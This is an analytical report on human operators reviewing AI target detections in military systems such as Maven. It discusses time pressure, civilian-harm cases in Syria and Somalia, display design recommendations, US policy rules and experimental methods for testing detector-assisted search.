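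A single desk staffed around the clock would have 86 seconds to review each target at 1,000 targets a day, and 17 seconds at 5,000. The military would use more than one desk. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people shared 5,000 targets a day, each would review 250, with just under three minutes per target in a 12-hour shift without breaks. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different settings. In three minutes, an operator can confirm that a box contains a truck but often can't find out who is in it.

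Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. The system showed him little about why it had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and GZERO Media does not report how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, quick acceptance may have caused few errors. But a log of his clicks would record human approval of every target, whether or not he had examined each one carefully.

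GZERO Media attributes the fivefold rise to the language models, including Anthropic's Claude, that the military later added to Maven, which now takes in more than 179 data feeds. Maven's image detectors find objects in pictures and video, while language models of this kind are mainly used to search, combine and summarise text. They could speed up the handling of targets even if the detectors drew the same boxes as before, so the rise is not evidence of better target detection.

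The two kinds of software also need different checks. An operator can compare a "truck" box with the image beneath it. If language model output wrongly links a truck to a militia, the operator can't see the mistake in the image and has to go back to the original report. The targeter's "accept" button may have covered both kinds of claim, so the anecdote isn't direct evidence about bounding boxes.

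Independent sources may also become harder to find. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the military's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others for analysing data. Switching between fewer screens should save operators effort. However, if an error enters the shared system, they may have no separate system to check it against.

The operator isn't always to blame for insufficient checking. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's and not a case of individual automation bias. Similarly, a commander who assigns 300 marks an hour to someone who can check 180 is responsible for the insufficient checking that results.

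### A vehicle that people had missed

A 2019 strike in Syria shows that a detector can work as intended and still contribute to a wrongful attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the strike, drawing on Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR, the US public broadcaster. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

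By this account, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not released the results of a second review.

If the account is right, the detector found a real vehicle when the people watching were too busy to find it themselves, which is the help a target display is meant to provide. But the detector could not identify who was inside, and the busy team had little time to find out. Saving time on the search helps civilians only if someone uses that time to check who is in the vehicle.

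### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, published in November 2026 by The Intercept and by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, also looks at a whole campaign. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it.

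The number of US strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Comparing the periods before and after Maven was introduced wouldn't isolate its effect, because other things changed too.

The number of strikes was one such change. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) describes a massive increase under President Trump, with more than 100 strikes between early 2017 and March 2019. The annual total reached 63 in 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), a record that stood until 2025. More strikes can cause more deaths even if each one becomes safer, as these invented figures show:

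| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 30 | 0.20 | 6 |
| After, if the aid has no effect | 60 | 0.20 | 12 |
| After, if the aid prevents a quarter of deaths | 60 | 0.15 | 9 |

In the last row, deaths rise by half although the aid saves lives. Dividing deaths by strikes would remove this problem but not the effect of looser rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The designation may also have changed how deaths were counted, since experts told the outlet that the military could now class more dead civilians as combatants.

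The figures for civilian deaths are also in dispute. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?"), citing The Guardian, reports that US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths during its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. In 2019, the command claimed that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017. Amnesty International alleged the same day that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

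According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' data is an important source, but its broad criteria risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Such errors would affect the totals more than the trend if they were equally common before and after December 2017, but they could distort the trend too if other forces also stepped up their attacks.

A strike on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival, killed a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a US task force watched live video of a pickup truck, logged each "adult male" who got in or out, and mistook the woman and child for a man. The task force made this mistake while watching the video closely, and a box around the truck would not have corrected it. It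 is hard to isolate one cause, because the strike also took place under the loosened rules and some of the staff were inexperienced.

The Somalia analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused additional deaths, and it provides almost no evidence about whether Maven's boxes, labels or scores misled anyone. It is more useful for challenging advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm. To support those claims, the military would have to compare strikes with and without Maven's detections in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. To judge the display's effect, it would also need to know what the operators saw on the screen and how long they had to check it.

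## How should such a display be designed and tested?

Most of the detailed advice on how to mark targets comes from general research on attention and memory, and researchers have tested only parts of it on target displays. Official rules call for an interface that operators can understand but set no minimum accuracy for its marks. To find out whether a display helps, testers need to compare operators alone, the detector alone and both together on the same images.

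### The Army Research Laboratory's recommendations

In the DSIAC Journal (2020), a US defence periodical, Larkin and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published seven recommendations for rifle sights and head-up displays used by soldiers on foot.

| Recommendation | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Show threat information on a graded scale, not as yes or no | A yes-or-no mark may keep switching as the software changes its estimate, and a certain non-threat can stand out more than an uncertain threat |
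| Highlight the target itself, not a region around it | The soldier doesn't have to attend to the mark and the object separately |
| Build confidence into the highlight | A percentage beside the mark is one more thing to read and remember |
| Start with yellow | Soldiers may confuse red with the aiming mark and green with foliage, and colour-blind soldiers have trouble with both |
| Change the highlight gradually | Sudden changes draw attention away from other targets |
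| Test with threats that change | People hide weapons and take them out again |
| Test with unmarked targets and false marks | Real detectors make both errors |

The second and third recommendations are based on the limits of visual memory and on feature integration theory, according to which people process three shades of one colour more easily than three different colours. Larkin and colleagues therefore suggest marking every person the detector finds with a faint glow of a single colour. The glow gets brighter as the estimated probability of a threat rises.

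The highlight is meant to convey identity, uncertainty and priority, but a single level of brightness can't keep these apart. Suppose the software multiplies each object's probability by a weight for its importance. A possible launcher with a probability of 0.4 and a weight of 10 gets a brightness of 4, and so does a probable truck with a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 5, so the operator can't distinguish them by brightness.

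As an alternative, they suggest varying the size of the glow, but a soldier could take a growing glow to mean that a person is coming closer. They mention that people often misread the widening cone on a hurricane forecast as a growing storm, when it shows growing uncertainty about the storm's path.

The experimental support is uneven. Kneusel and Mozer's results with satellite images favour graded marking with confidence built in, though its advantage over boxes was uncertain. Neither of the headset experiments by Gardony and colleagues tested a glow that shows confidence. The glow in the first did not show confidence, and the second showed the confidence estimate in a separate bar or row of dots, which goes against the third recommendation.

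The evidence for yellow highlights comes from two experiments in indoor simulators. Reiner and colleagues compared yellow highlights with no highlights, so their result shows that yellow can work but doesn't show whether it works better than other colours. Larkin and colleagues say yellow still needs testing in natural light and outdoor terrain. They base their case for gradual changes on laboratory studies of attention rather than trials of target displays.

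### What official rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may find, identify or prioritise possible targets but a person selects the ones to attack. It requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

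The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September with no sign of a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest that can be confirmed. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

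An analyst's software for satellite images may fall outside the directive if it isn't part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for displays like Maven's, whose detections can pass through several programs before anyone fires.

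MIL-STD-1472, the US military's general standard for human engineering, covers matters such as legible text, colour coding and the layout of controls. Revision H, from 2020, is the latest version that can be confirmed. The standard binds a supplier only if the contract includes it.

Allied guidance is even broader. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include explainability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. A US-led declaration from 2023, endorsed by more than 50 governments, calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. Neither is legally binding. None of these documents sets a minimum precision or a maximum calibration error, so a display could comply with all of them and still show misleading scores.

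### Operator alone, detector alone, and both together

Many experiments compare people with and without an aid. Also testing the detector alone shows whether the person improves on its output or makes it worse. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) compared all three conditions.

In one study, 120 observers looked for people holding weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, zero to three of them armed. A real neural-network detector drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around the others, and hid boxes that scored below 0.8.

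Each participant did two 20-minute sessions. One group of 30 had the detector in both sessions, one had it in neither, one had it only in the first and one only in the second. This helps separate the effect of the detector from the effect of practice.

Deza and colleagues divided observers by whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the detector's. The table gives results for the smallest, hardest targets. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

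| Who searched | Sensitivity (d′) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker observers alone | 2.42 | 72% | 3.4% |
| Weaker observers with the detector | 2.62 | 73% | 2.3% |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | 79% | 2.5% |
| Stronger observers alone | 2.84 | 85% | 3.4% |
| Stronger observers with the detector | 3.13 | 88% | 2.6% |

Both groups did better with the detector, but the middle row shows that the weaker observers did no better with it than it did alone. If the observers' errors had been independent of the detector's, ideal use of both would have given the weaker group a d′ of √(2.42² + 2.78²), or about 3.7. The stronger observers did better than the detector alone, which is a reason to test operators of different abilities and report more than an average.

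The main benefit was fewer false alarms, and the drop was statistically reliable in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is less certain, because Deza and colleagues found no significant difference between the second sessions of observers with and without the detector. Sorting people by their scores in the experiment also exaggerates the gap between the groups, since some people end up in the stronger group by luck. Sorting them by a separate test beforehand would avoid this.

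Eye tracking showed that, with the detector on, observers typically looked at a target by the third place their eyes came to rest. However, the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them did not clearly fall. The boxes seem to have led people to some targets sooner without making the search more complete.

### Making the test realistic

The detector in that experiment drew boxes only around people, never around objects such as rocks or sheds. A military test should use the detector's real output on images it was not trained on, including its missed targets, false boxes and wrong labels. Errors that researchers place at random are often easier to spot than a real detector's errors, which tend to occur where the image is confusing.

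Targets should also be rare in the test images, which makes testing slow. In Deza and colleagues' experiment, 62.5% of the images contained at least one armed person. If only one image in 50 contains a target, a set of 2,000 images has 40 to find. If an operator finds 70% of them, that rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, even after more than five and a half hours of work at 10 seconds per image. Testers could choose between designs using image sets where targets are common, then test the best design in long sessions where targets are rare.

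Tests should also vary time pressure, for example by showing operators images at a steady pace and then raising it until a backlog forms. Some sessions should use a new season, sensor or viewing angle, along with decoys and civilian objects that look like targets. Operators should get only the warnings they would get in service, since a special briefing could make them unusually careful.

Each operator should work with marks on some images and without them on others, so that nobody benefits from remembering a scene. Other operators should see the same images with the marked and unmarked sets swapped. A condition with perfect marks is also worth including, as Graybeal and colleagues did in their search experiment. If operators still do poorly with perfect marks, a better detector won't solve the problem.

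Testers need to count unmarked targets separately because an overall improvement can hide a loss. These figures are invented:

| Targets | Number | Found by operators without marks | Found by operators with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the detector | 40 | 29 | 38 |
| Missed by the detector | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Operators find 84% of all targets with marks and 70% without, but with marks they find fewer of the targets that the detector missed. If the enemy adopts new camouflage, the detector might mark only 20 of the 50 targets. Operators who still find the same share of the targets it marks and of those it misses would then find 31 with marks and 32 or 33 without, so the display would be slightly harmful even though they use it exactly as before.

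A test should therefore record:

- missed targets, separately for those with and without a mark
- false boxes and wrong labels that operators accepted
- correct boxes and labels that operators rejected
- time per image, and the number of images left unexamined
- operators' confidence in each answer, to compare with their accuracy
- where operators looked, or at least which parts of the image they enlarged
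- workload

Before they see the results, the testers should decide how many extra false reports they would accept to avoid one missed target. Otherwise, a supplier can cite whichever measure improved.

### A radar display that cut misses but raised false alarms

Changing the display can affect accuracy even if the detector stays the same. In *A Spatial Display for Ground-Penetrating Radar Change Detection*, Quimby (2013) redesigned the screen of Gopher, an experimental vehicle that looks for buried objects. Gopher drives a route it has driven before and stops when the radar detects a large enough change in the ground. The operator then decides whether there is an object or a false alarm.

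The old display arranged the radar data by time. Quimby's version put the data on a map, with triangles pointing to the signal that had made the vehicle stop. It also showed places without radar data in grey, whereas the old display had given them a value of zero, which made them look the same as ground with nothing in it.

Thirty staff and students at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, judged 102 scenarios on each display. The reported gains were a relative rise of 4.7% in correct answers and a relative drop of 29% in misses. The table shows the results as shares of all scenarios, with false alarms calculated from the other two rows.

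| Answer | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Missed object | 18.5% | 13.1% |
| False alarm | 14.9% | 17.2% |

With the new display, volunteers missed fewer objects but raised more false alarms. Because half the scenarios contained an object, these changes correspond to a rise in the hit rate from about 63% to 74% and in the false-alarm rate from about 30% to 34%. By the formulas in the first section, d′ rose from 0.86 to 1.04 and the criterion fell from 0.10 to −0.12. The new display made people somewhat better at telling objects from noise and more willing to answer "object".

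Whether that is a good trade depends on how common objects are. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 stops are for real objects and operators perform as they did in the test. They would miss about 13 objects instead of 18 or 19, but dig at about 327 harmless places instead of 283. For buried bombs, the extra digging is probably worth it. Gopher's operators had a policy of investigating every alert, so either display would save them work.

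The experiment can't show which change to the display helped, because Quimby introduced them all together. It also didn't cover objects the radar software missed, since each scenario began with an alert.

Two experts who had helped design and test Gopher ranked only 10th and 11th out of 32 people with the new display. Designers who test their own display may therefore learn little about how well it works for others.

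### Checking the detector during and after use

Operators need to be able to see the image without marks, because a box or glow can cover the details that would show the mark is wrong. A key that hides the marks while held down is a simple way to do this. Using it takes time, and in the earlier example of 150 marks an hour, adding 2 seconds to each 20-second check would raise the average wait from 50 seconds to about two minutes.

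For important decisions, a second analyst could judge the unmarked image without knowing the first analyst's answer. Quimby's results suggest that independent opinions are valuable. When he used a computer to combine 15 volunteers' answers, weighted by their confidence, the group did about as well as the best individuals at settings that caught at least 90% of the objects. Few units can spare 15 people for one image, so using a second analyst for a small number of cases is more practical.

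An operator should also be able to switch the marks off for longer, for example in snow. But someone may forget they are off, or take over a shift without knowing. An image without boxes could then mean that the detector found nothing, that it has stopped working, or that the marks are hidden. Quimby's grey areas suggest giving each of these states its own clear sign on the screen.

Explaining only some detections is a newer idea. In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that runs continuously at 35 images a second and explains a detection only if its label is on a list of high-priority classes such as tanks and weapons, its confidence score is in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or the operator asks.

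The explanation is a map of which parts of the image contributed to the score. The method, SHAP, works out how much the score changes when each part is added, averaged over the possible orders. Suppose a detector's score for "truck" is 0.10 with both the vehicle's chassis and its shadow hidden, 0.50 with only the chassis visible, 0.30 with only the shadow, and 0.90 with both:

chassis: [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.50

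shadow: [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.30

The two contributions add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An operator who sees that the shadow contributed that much might look again. But the calculation grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, which would take about 29 seconds to run one after another at 35 images a second, so software normally uses a sample of them.

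Al-Omari and colleagues expect such maps to help operators reject false detections and avoid attacks on friendly vehicles. They did not test this with operators, and left the effects on accuracy, decision time and confidence to future work. Operators might trust a detection more just because it comes with an explanation. A map centred on the turret shows that the detector used the turret, but does not rule out a good decoy, which also has one.

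The automatic triggers can also miss errors made with high confidence. If the detector labels a civilian lorry "military truck" with a score of 0.90, the score is outside the uncertain range, and trucks are not among the high-priority classes that Al-Omari and colleagues give as examples. The operator would have to suspect the error before asking for an explanation. Showing explanations for a random sample of confident detections could reveal some of these mistakes, but it would interrupt the operator more often.

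Training should include real examples of the detector's failures, shown next to similar cases that it got right. A general warning may only make people more cautious, as it seems to have done with the radar analysts in Setter and colleagues' study. Specific examples could teach operators which detections to doubt, though this needs testing too. The lessons go out of date when the detector changes, so each new version requires new examples and more of the operators' time.

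Logs let investigators reconstruct what an operator saw. A useful log records the image, the detector's version, the threshold, the marks on the screen, the operator's answer and the time taken. It should also include detections that scored below the threshold, since these show whether the detector gave a missed vehicle a low score or didn't detect it. At 300 detections per image, 100 bytes each and 30 images a second, the detections take up about 3.2 gigabytes an hour, not counting the video.

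Logging may create bigger problems than storage. A log would be valuable to an enemy because it shows what a force was watching and which objects its detector misses. It also records everything the operators do, and they may work differently if they expect blame for each click. The log alone can't show whether an accepted box was correct, so units need to set aside staff to check a sample of detections, and of images in which the detector found nothing, against other sources.
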